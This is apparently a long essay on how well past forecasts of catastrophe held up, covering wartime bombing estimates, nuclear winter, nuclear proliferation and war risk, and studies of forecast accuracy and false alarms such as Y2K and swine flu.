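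One wartime forecast gained an undeserved reputation for accuracy. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood calculated what 500 bombers would do to Coventry, and a government book later claimed that the raid that November had exactly confirmed their figures for damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as the forecast assumed. If the totals matched, each bomb must have done about twice the harm that Bernal and Garwood expected.

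### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

Later raids came closer to what people had feared. Allied bombing killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg in the summer of 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in February 1945. In Tokyo, on the night of 9 March 1945, about 1,700 tons of bombs killed more than 80,000 people. That was nearly 50 deaths per ton, almost three times the rate that the British planners had assumed.

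The planners were therefore partly wrong about the date and the victims. Nobody in 1939 had a bomber force like those of 1945. The planners had also based their ratio on high explosive, while fire caused most of the deaths in these three cities. Churchill had told Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack.

Even so, the 1937 forecast was too high. It predicted that bombing would kill 600,000 people in Britain, more than one per cent of the population, in sixty days. Years of much heavier bombing killed about half of one per cent of German civilians, and the historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in all of Europe from 1939 to 1945.

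### The chain from fires to famine

Nuclear winter also starts with fire. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. They calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons, or several billion tons of TNT, could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Burning the centres of major cities with only 100 megatons might cause months of frost. In *Foreign Affairs* the same winter, Sagan (1983) urged governments to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, below the level that could cause such a catastrophe.

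Nobody can test the whole forecast without a nuclear war, so scientists estimate each step separately. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, describe the steps as far as the climate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, continues to harvests and society and lists what remains uncertain. The main disputes and gaps are these:

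| Step | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|
| War | How many weapons the two sides would use, and how many would hit cities |
| Fires | How much fuel modern cities hold, and how well rubble burns |
| Soot | How much black carbon a burning city gives off |
| Height | Whether the smoke would rise above the rain |
| Time aloft | How quickly rain and other processes would remove it |
| Cooling | How far and for how long temperatures would fall, especially in the oceans |
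| Harvests | How crops would respond to sudden cold, and how people would adapt |

The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, as its instructions required. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and people would respond. Uncertainty also builds up from one step to the next.

The authors of the 1983 paper showed how much it builds up when they reviewed their work in 1990. Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, estimated that a full-scale war would burn about five billion tons of fuel and produce 105 million tons of soot. Each gram of soot absorbs as much light as a black sheet of about seven square metres. If a fifth of the soot rains out at once and the rest spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, which covers 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres, its optical depth is

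1.05 × 10¹⁴ g × 7 m²/g × 0.8 ÷ (2.55 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 2.3.

An optical depth of *d* lets through a fraction e⁻ᵈ of the light from directly overhead, so a depth of 2.3 lets through about 10 per cent. Turco and colleagues gave a range for every input. With all the low values, the optical depth is 0.24 and 79 per cent of the light gets through. With all the high values, it is 10.4 and only about 0.003 per cent gets through. The inputs are unlikely to all err in the same direction, but the range runs from a dim summer to almost complete darkness.

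Since 1983 they had cut some estimates of fuel, such as the timber in buildings, to between a third and a half of the earliest figures, but raised the amount of soot per ton of fuel five- or sixfold. Their estimate of the average cooling over land hardly changed: it was 10–25 °C in 1983 and 10–20 °C in 1990. This similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the large changes in the inputs had partly cancelled out.

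### The milder results of 1986

The 1983 model had treated land and ocean separately and used the average sunlight for the year. Three-dimensional models added winds and seasons, and in them the oceans, which cool slowly, kept the land warmer. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, concluded from such models that the cooling would be milder and the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". That November, in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the theory had been laid to rest.

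In the three-dimensional climate simulations that Turco and colleagues reviewed in 1990, smoke released in July cooled the land between 30 and 70 degrees north by about 5 °C in the low-smoke case, 13 °C in the middle case and 22 °C in the high-smoke case. In the middle case, frost could strike farmland in midsummer. The same smoke released in winter, when there is less sunlight to block, cooled the land by only several degrees.

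Critics sometimes exaggerate how much the forecast cooling has shrunk. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a sceptical climate blog, contrasts a later single-digit fall in temperature with continental cooling of about −25 °C in the original forecast. But −25 °C was the temperature the land might reach, not the size of the fall. Later figures may also refer to a much smaller war, or to an average that includes the oceans.

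### Kuwait, Canada and Los Alamos

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the earth (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), but they disagree about whether much of it would get there. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres up, has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Smoke can reach the stratosphere gradually, because sunlight warms the black particles and the warmed air carries them higher.

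A partial test came in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. In January of that year, Sagan had warned that smoke from burning wells might rise high enough to damage harvests across South Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the harvests survived. Because the wells did burn, this forecast can be checked against the outcome, and it overstated the danger. Sagan later admitted the error.

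Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* counts the failure of the Kuwait forecasts as evidence against nuclear winter. It is some evidence, because both predictions relied on sunlight to loft the smoke. But a burning city centre might form a firestorm, a single intense fire with one large column of hot air. Kuwait did not test that case, because its wells produced separate plumes scattered over a wide area.

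By contrast, smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 lofted itself well into the stratosphere, as the theory predicts, according to satellite measurements that Schiff cites in *Nuclear Winter Update*. Palladium replies that the smoke then dispersed much faster than the nuclear-winter models implied. Neither result applies directly to burning cities, because forest smoke contains less soot than smoke from oil and plastics.

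In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan with about a hundred small weapons, modelling the fire instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. Earlier studies of such a war had projected cooling of 1 to 2 °C, a figure quoted by the blog energyskeptic. In the simulation no firestorm formed and most of the soot stayed low, so the effect on climate was negligible. The team had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, and critics objected that the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities hold much more fuel. According to Scouras and colleagues, most other recent studies of such a war still predict global effects.

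Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. He suspects the laboratories of protecting their interests, but adds that the civilian scientists were not politically neutral either. Edward Teller, who had once asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, was the best-known doubter of the 1980s. He argued that the uncertainties were too great to know what would happen, which is close to what the National Academies concluded in 2025. Possible bias is a reason to check each side's calculations, but measuring how much fuel cities hold would do more to settle the dispute.

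### Counting the hungry

The largest estimated death tolls come from the last step, famine. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than two billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* gives the range of published estimates as one to five billion. Xia's team assumed amounts of soot instead of modeling the fires, so its estimates depend on that much soot reaching the stratosphere.

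The team also assumed that countries would stop trading food. That might happen, and governments could make matters worse by hoarding, but people could also eat the grain they now feed to animals, plant hardier crops or build up stocks beforehand. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on such measures, but field trials under the conditions of a nuclear winter have barely begun. British planners multiplied the tonnage of bombs by a fixed casualty ratio even though people would take shelter or leave, and a famine forecast can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that people won't change their behaviour.

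The milder models, the Kuwait fires and the Los Alamos simulation are reasons to lower estimates of the danger, but they do not refute the forecast, which applies only if there is a nuclear war.

Even a nuclear war today would not fully test the 1983 paper. Many early studies assumed that the two sides would use tens of thousands of powerful warheads, while the largest war that the National Academies proposed for future modelling involves 2,000. If such a war caused less cooling than Sagan and his colleagues predicted, the smaller arsenals might be part of the reason.

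## Would the weapons spread and be used? Forecasts of proliferation and nuclear war

Every estimate of famine after a nuclear war assumes that a war occurs. That depends on whether governments build nuclear weapons and then use them, and nobody can predict those decisions from physics. After 1945, many well-informed people expected the weapons to spread quickly, and some thought that a nuclear war was bound to follow.

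### Fifteen, twenty or twenty-five nuclear powers

In March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Four countries then had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that ten countries might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries.

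China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel probably had weapons by 1967, and India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. That makes six nuclear powers in 1970 and six or seven in 1975, depending on whether India counts. Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine today, because Pakistan and North Korea have joined, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them.

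*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's numbers to a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as costs fell. Two of the eight had the weapons by 1973, and two more built them later.

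McNamara had also estimated how soon each country could test a weapon and how much it wanted one. He estimated that Canada needed only a year or two but rated its motivation very low. Among the countries without weapons, he judged that only China, Israel and West Germany had both at least moderate motivation and the ability to test within ten years. Adding those three to the four countries that already had weapons gives seven, which is close to the true number for 1975, although West Germany was not one of them.

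Three months after Kennedy spoke, the American intelligence agencies made a much calmer forecast in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They also named eight countries that could build and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years, with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. A minimal programme would cost only $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. But the agencies believed only China had started one, and they expected Israel to try unless outsiders stopped it. They correctly concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely in the next ten years. They also said the first Chinese test would most likely come in late 1964 or later, and it came in October 1964.

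The agencies' forecasts were better than McNamara's because they gave more weight to what governments wanted. They wrote that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. Rostow (1964), the State Department's head of policy planning, concluded in his memorandum *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* that the United States should study what influenced each government's decision about nuclear weapons and act on those influences.

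According to The National Archives, British military chiefs judged in December 1945 that 17 countries had the potential to make atomic weapons, mainly because those countries had the raw material nearby or in their colonies. The chiefs believed that the United States was already producing 50 bombs a year, but its whole stockpile the following summer was nine. They also thought that Britain and Canada together could be making 60 a year by 1950, but Britain did not test its first bomb until 1952.

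| Forecast | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 or 7 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Perhaps 8 new ones by 1973 | 2 |
| CIA, June 1963 | No widespread proliferation by 1973 | Correct |

The agencies' later forecasts were less accurate about individual countries. An estimate finished days after the Chinese test named India as the only new country likely to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The agencies were right about India but missed Israel. In 1966, according to Lavoy, they thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the countries most likely to want the weapons in the following decade, and that all three would need substantial outside help. South Africa needed less than they thought. Egypt asked the Soviet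 Union and China for bombs, and both refused.

### Snow's certainty and Russell's three futures

C. P. Snow was a novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a British official. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to a meeting of American scientists in December 1960, he said that governments had to choose between a risk and "a certainty of disaster". The risk was to accept some limit on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests. Otherwise, he said, the arms race would speed up, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

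Between Snow's forecast and the end of 1970, no nuclear explosion happened outside a planned test. The closest event to what Snow feared happened in January 1966, when an American bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. The ordinary explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. It scattered plutonium over the fields but did not start a chain reaction.

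The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a test ban in 1963, but it allowed underground tests, and the arms race continued. Snow could have argued that the ban meant his condition was not met, but such a limited treaty would hardly have prevented something that was otherwise certain.

Snow based his certainty on statistics, arguing that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, an explosion does eventually become almost certain, but the argument does not establish when. For an explosion to be 99 per cent likely within ten years, the risk would have to be about 37 per cent every year, and Snow gave no reason to think it was that high.

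In "The Future of Mankind", from *Unpopular Essays* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would control all the major weapons in the world. None of them happened. Russell left out the possibility that hostile states would stay heavily armed for fifty years without attacking each other. This was foreseeable, since Brodie had argued in 1946 that armed forces would now exist mainly to avert wars.

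### Why so few countries built the bomb

One explanation is that the warnings were partly self-defeating because people acted on them. In 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which President Lyndon Johnson had set up after the Chinese test, told him that a major American effort had a good chance of stopping or slowing the spread. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Lavoy says the spread slowed considerably because Johnson had made nonproliferation a priority.

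Kennedy made his forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful," but it is unclear what success he meant. He was answering a question about a ban on all tests, and the talks on that ban failed. The narrower treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground tests, was a weak obstacle to proliferation. The CIA thought it would discourage countries politically and psychologically, but another group of American analysts judged that the cost of testing underground was unlikely to deter a government, and India's explosion in 1974 was underground. Kennedy's forecast was too high if he meant the full test ban, but it cannot be scored if he meant the whole effort against proliferation.

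The CIA's success is evidence that the warnings only partly explain why proliferation stayed limited. In June 1963, before either treaty existed, the agencies expected little proliferation because most governments capable of building the weapons did not want them enough. Alliances were part of the reason. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, and the agencies thought its interest would grow only if it began to doubt that its allies, above all the United States, would use their nuclear weapons to defend it.

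Sweden is better evidence for the treaties' effect. It belonged to no alliance, could have tested a bomb two or three years after deciding to, and kept postponing the decision. The CIA expected that decision to depend largely on how many other countries acquired the weapons. Few did, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because such decisions are linked, a forecaster who is wrong about one country is likely to be wrong about several. McNamara had rated both Japan's and India's motivation to build a bomb as low but dependent on China. After China tested a bomb, India eventually built one, but Japan did not.

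American intelligence analysts concluded in 1985 that the incentives to build nuclear weapons had been weaker than people once thought. The political scientist John Mueller goes further. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009) he argues that the danger was always exaggerated, because most governments that considered the bomb found it an expensive way to gain very little. His argument fits Canada and Italy well but Pakistan and North Korea badly, since both are poor countries that made great sacrifices to get the bomb.

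The old restraints are now under strain. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Several European states, including Germany, want arrangements with France and Britain like those that let NATO members share in American nuclear weapons. A SIPRI researcher told DW, the German broadcaster, that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Sharing arrangements do not add to the nine nuclear powers, but the interest in them shows that governments that once relied on American protection alone are seeking additional protection.

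### Why nobody has used one since Nagasaki

Fear of retaliation explains why nuclear powers have not attacked each other, but it does not so easily explain why they have not used nuclear weapons against countries that lack them. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using its own. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this largely to a taboo that developed after 1945. The taboo was still forming in 1955, when President Dwight Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. If warnings like Snow's helped to create the taboo, they made their own predictions less likely to come true.

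Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons made much difference to the peace. He argues that the Soviet Union and the United States both came out of the Second World War as great powers, and that neither wanted to fight another war like it, with or without atomic bombs. He compares a nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a conventional one to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more horrible to imagine, but nobody reasonably content with life will make either.

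But the First World War had also been horrible, and it did not prevent the Second. Mueller's argument depends on leaders being content with what they have, and Adolf Hitler was not. The argument also applies only to a war that somebody chooses. A government that wanted peace might still launch its missiles if it believed the enemy's were already on the way.

### The false alarm of September 1983

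Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from a base in the United States, and soon afterwards four more. An American missile would take about half an hour to arrive. Relations were unusually bad because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

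Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He doubted it, because he expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars, which would detect the missiles only later in their flight, showed nothing. He was still unsure when he reported a false alarm, but no missiles arrived in the minutes that followed. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm.

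It is hard to know how close this came to war. Much of the story comes from Petrov, who told it after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If he had passed the warning on as real, his commanders might also have noticed that there were only five missiles, or waited for radar confirmation. If another officer would have had an even chance of confirming the attack, and the leadership would then have had a one in ten chance of launching, the alarm carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Both starting figures are invented, and halving each would lower the risk to about 1 per cent. But ten independent incidents at 5 per cent each would carry a 40 per cent chance of at least one war, so luck could have played a large part even if no single incident was likely to end badly.

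### What eighty quiet years imply

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, and one year's result does not affect the next, the chance of eighty years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a steady risk of 10 per cent a year and fairly strong evidence against 3 per cent. It is only weak evidence against 1 per cent, since eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent.

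Someone in 1945 might have thought that yearly risks of nuclear war of 0.1, 1 and 3 per cent were equally plausible. After eighty years without a nuclear war, she should give them probabilities of about 63, 31 and 6 per cent. Her average estimate of the yearly risk falls from 1.4 per cent to about 0.55 per cent, but her updated probabilities still imply a 27 per cent chance of a nuclear war in the next eighty years.

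The risk has also varied from year to year. Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between one in three and even. If the risk of nuclear war was one in three that year and 0.1 per cent in each of the other 79, the chance of avoiding one for all eighty years was about 62 per cent, higher than with a steady 1 per cent. The absence of nuclear war therefore does not show that Kennedy's estimate was too high.

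Past averages are also a poor guide if conditions change. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the world total of about 12,200 warheads to start rising after decades of decline. In 1963 the CIA predicted that nuclear weapons would make regional enemies more prudent but make any fighting between them more dangerous. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to contain the conflict.

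## What a collection of past forecasts can and cannot show

Kennedy expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than did, and Churchill underestimated the power of the atomic bomb. A few such errors do not show how often forecasters are wrong, or whether they usually err in the same direction. Measuring that requires a large set of forecasts scored by the same rule. Several researchers have compiled such sets, and the share of forecasts they found correct ranges from 14 to 76 per cent.

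### Scores for long-range forecasts

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. It listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive defences against ballistic missiles.

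Whether 45 per cent is a poor result depends on how sure the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They called a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means a chance of between 17 and 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the hundred on the main list a chance above 83 per cent. A forecaster who says 83 per cent a hundred times and is right 45 times has a Brier score of 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 per cent. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with a list of what was very likely to happen.

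Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts for 2020, drawn from five sources of the 1990s, including a war novel, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. By contrast, a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded.

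Much of the gap may come from the scoring rules. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. A system forecast in 1990 for 2020 would have had to appear between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had arrived.

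| Forecasts | Test | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, 1967 for 2000 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight experts | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies, 1990s for 2020 | A working system exists by the date | 76%, with partial credit |
| Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, Fye's team | The event happens near the predicted year | 14% |
| 18 predictions about mental health care, 1981 for 2011 | The predicted development happens, or fails to happen, as forecast | 72% |

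Kott and Perconti's test is also weak evidence about forecasts of danger. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they judged whether a technology existed, not how much harm it could do. A 1940 forecast of a uranium bomb by 1945 would have been scored as correct even if it didn't mention how powerful the bomb would be. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that something might be possible if research went well became a forecast that it would exist. Some of the forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another predicted no such guns on any aircraft or ground vehicle.

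The most useful result is that accuracy differed by kind of technology. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright had found the same pattern in *The Year 2000*, where about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right and fewer than half of the rest were. He suggested that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by extending the trend in explosives, and molecular assemblers have no record of steady improvement to extend.

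### What a percentage leaves out

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from studies of past forecasts for a foundation that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants, but concluded that he could learn very little from them. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and often nobody plans to check the results, so forecasters have little reason to be careful. He also paid for a follow-up to the Fye study that concentrated on long-range forecasts, but found it hard to learn from too.

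He also objects that the studies usually lack a baseline, the score an uninformed guesser would get. The 72 per cent for mental health care comes from 13 correct answers out of 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is probably not luck. But an informed person might have found most of the questions easy.

The choice of baseline can change how accurate a forecast looks. A forecaster in 1972 predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so his figure was less than 3 per cent too high. But the level was already about 327 when he made the forecast. He predicted a rise of 53, and the actual rise was about 42, so he overstated the rise by a quarter.

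The best evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to estimate the probability of events that could later be checked, such as a given state deploying a nuclear weapon within ten or 25 years. Their accuracy declined towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. In a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists were better than other experts at predicting nuclear proliferation up to 25 years ahead, but not at predicting changes to borders. This is encouraging for forecasts of proliferation, but the experts were judging a weapon that already existed.

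### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Studies of technology forecasts examine whether what was forecast arrived. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 paper for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined whether dangers that governments had acted on were real. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. Four met both of their conditions for a genuine false alarm: regulators had acted against the supposed risk, and later evidence had given at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

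| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella as a cause of autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

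In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme, because it seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

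The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the treatment of food with radiation, and a disease of maize.

Four of the 88 warnings were false by Hansen and Tickner's definition. Critics had already called all 88 false, so the figure of about 5 per cent measures how often those critics were right. It can't show what share of all warnings are false, because nobody knows how many warnings there were.

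The definition suits a study of regulation better than a study of forecasts. The claim that the vaccine caused autism was false and frightened many parents, but it does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner consider settled, 28 risks were real and four were not, so one in eight was a false alarm. Regulators ignored another 11 alarms, and at least one of those was real, since the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women. Counting all 11 as false would therefore overstate the share of false alarms, at 15 in 43, or more than a third.

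Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. The study first appeared in a journal as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that it used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. There is some support for his objection, because the list includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although food regulators generally consider it safe. But the list also errs in the other direction, classing the human form of mad cow disease as unsettled although by 2013 it had killed more than 170 people in Britain.

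Hansen and Tickner found only four genuine false alarms among 88 alleged ones, which suggests that critics of regulation exaggerate. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but their study does not support that comparison, because nobody searched for ignored dangers in the same way. The agency's first volume on the subject, in 2001, contained only cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors looked for false alarms and asked industry to suggest some, but found none that they thought strong enough to include.

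### Famous errors and missing forecasts

Several of the 88 cases came from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which covers "the most noteworthy scares" of half a century. Collections of sceptics' mistakes also favour notable cases. Many include Rutherford's remark about moonshine because it was so wrong.

Suppose that experts declare 1,000 inventions unworkable and are right about 900 of them. Writers later quote half of the wrong verdicts, because they make good stories, but only one in a hundred of the right ones. A reader will then find 50 wrong verdicts and nine right ones, and may conclude that experts who call something impossible are wrong 85 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A collection of failed warnings of disaster can mislead readers just as badly about people who give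 warnings.

Someone scoring past forecasts can avoid some selection bias by using a list that somebody else made. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, and judged them about thirty years later. Mazur therefore could not pick the cases that suited him, but Lawless had chosen warnings that caused a public controversy, so warnings that nobody noticed are still missing.

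A list of forecasts also omits the dangers that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their study, because a country can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from wasting money on one that never worked. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and chemists first warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. For more than forty years, everyone in effect put the danger at zero, but there was no forecast to score.

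### Forecasts too vague to score

In 1964 forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 and reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. Whether they were right depends on how these terms are defined. Muehlhauser asks how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable, and whether a machine that does well only on intelligence tests has a high IQ.

Researchers usually discard imprecise forecasts, which changes the mix of subjects in the sample. Forecasts of population or fuel consumption are easy to state exactly because governments already measure these things, and those quantities often follow a trend. Warnings about a new kind of weapon rarely have existing measurements or a trend to draw on. A study that keeps only precise forecasts may therefore make forecasters look better at predicting unfamiliar dangers than they are.

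A vague forecast is still worth scoring if it fails on every reasonable reading. In 1932 the British statesman Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that in the next war European civilisation would be "wiped out", mainly by air power. He did not define civilisation, but Europe's cities, governments and universities were working again within a few years of 1945. Palladium estimates that around 7 per cent of Europeans died in the Second World War, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Baldwin overstated the danger, but his forecast was too vague to measure by how much.

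### The year-2000 fault and recombinant DNA

Some warnings turn out wrong because people act on them. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could break down at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency considered this warning a possible false alarm for later study, but it is not among the 88 cases.

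The quiet new year is by itself only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose an observer gave the warning an even chance of being right, and the repairs a 90 per cent chance of working if it was. When nothing much happens, she should lower her estimate that the warning was right only from 50 per cent to 47, because a quiet day was likely either way.

Countries that did little to prepare are a better test. If a real danger would have left a country that made no repairs with only a 20 per cent chance of escaping trouble, a quiet day there should lower the observer's estimate of the probability that the danger was real to 17 per cent. Italy and Russia had done much less than the United States or Britain and also escaped serious trouble, which suggests that the worst warnings were exaggerated. But the test was imperfect, because those countries also used software that American companies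 had already repaired, and Russia depended less on computers.

Engineers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching programs fail. This test could not show how far the failures would spread, or whether it would have been cheaper to wait and fix each program when it broke. The sceptics have a good case on those two points.

The same test is more decisive for swine flu. The virus did not return anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976–77, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so Ford's vaccination programme cannot explain its absence.

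In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could spread drug resistance or cancer. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work under precautions, and no epidemic followed. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

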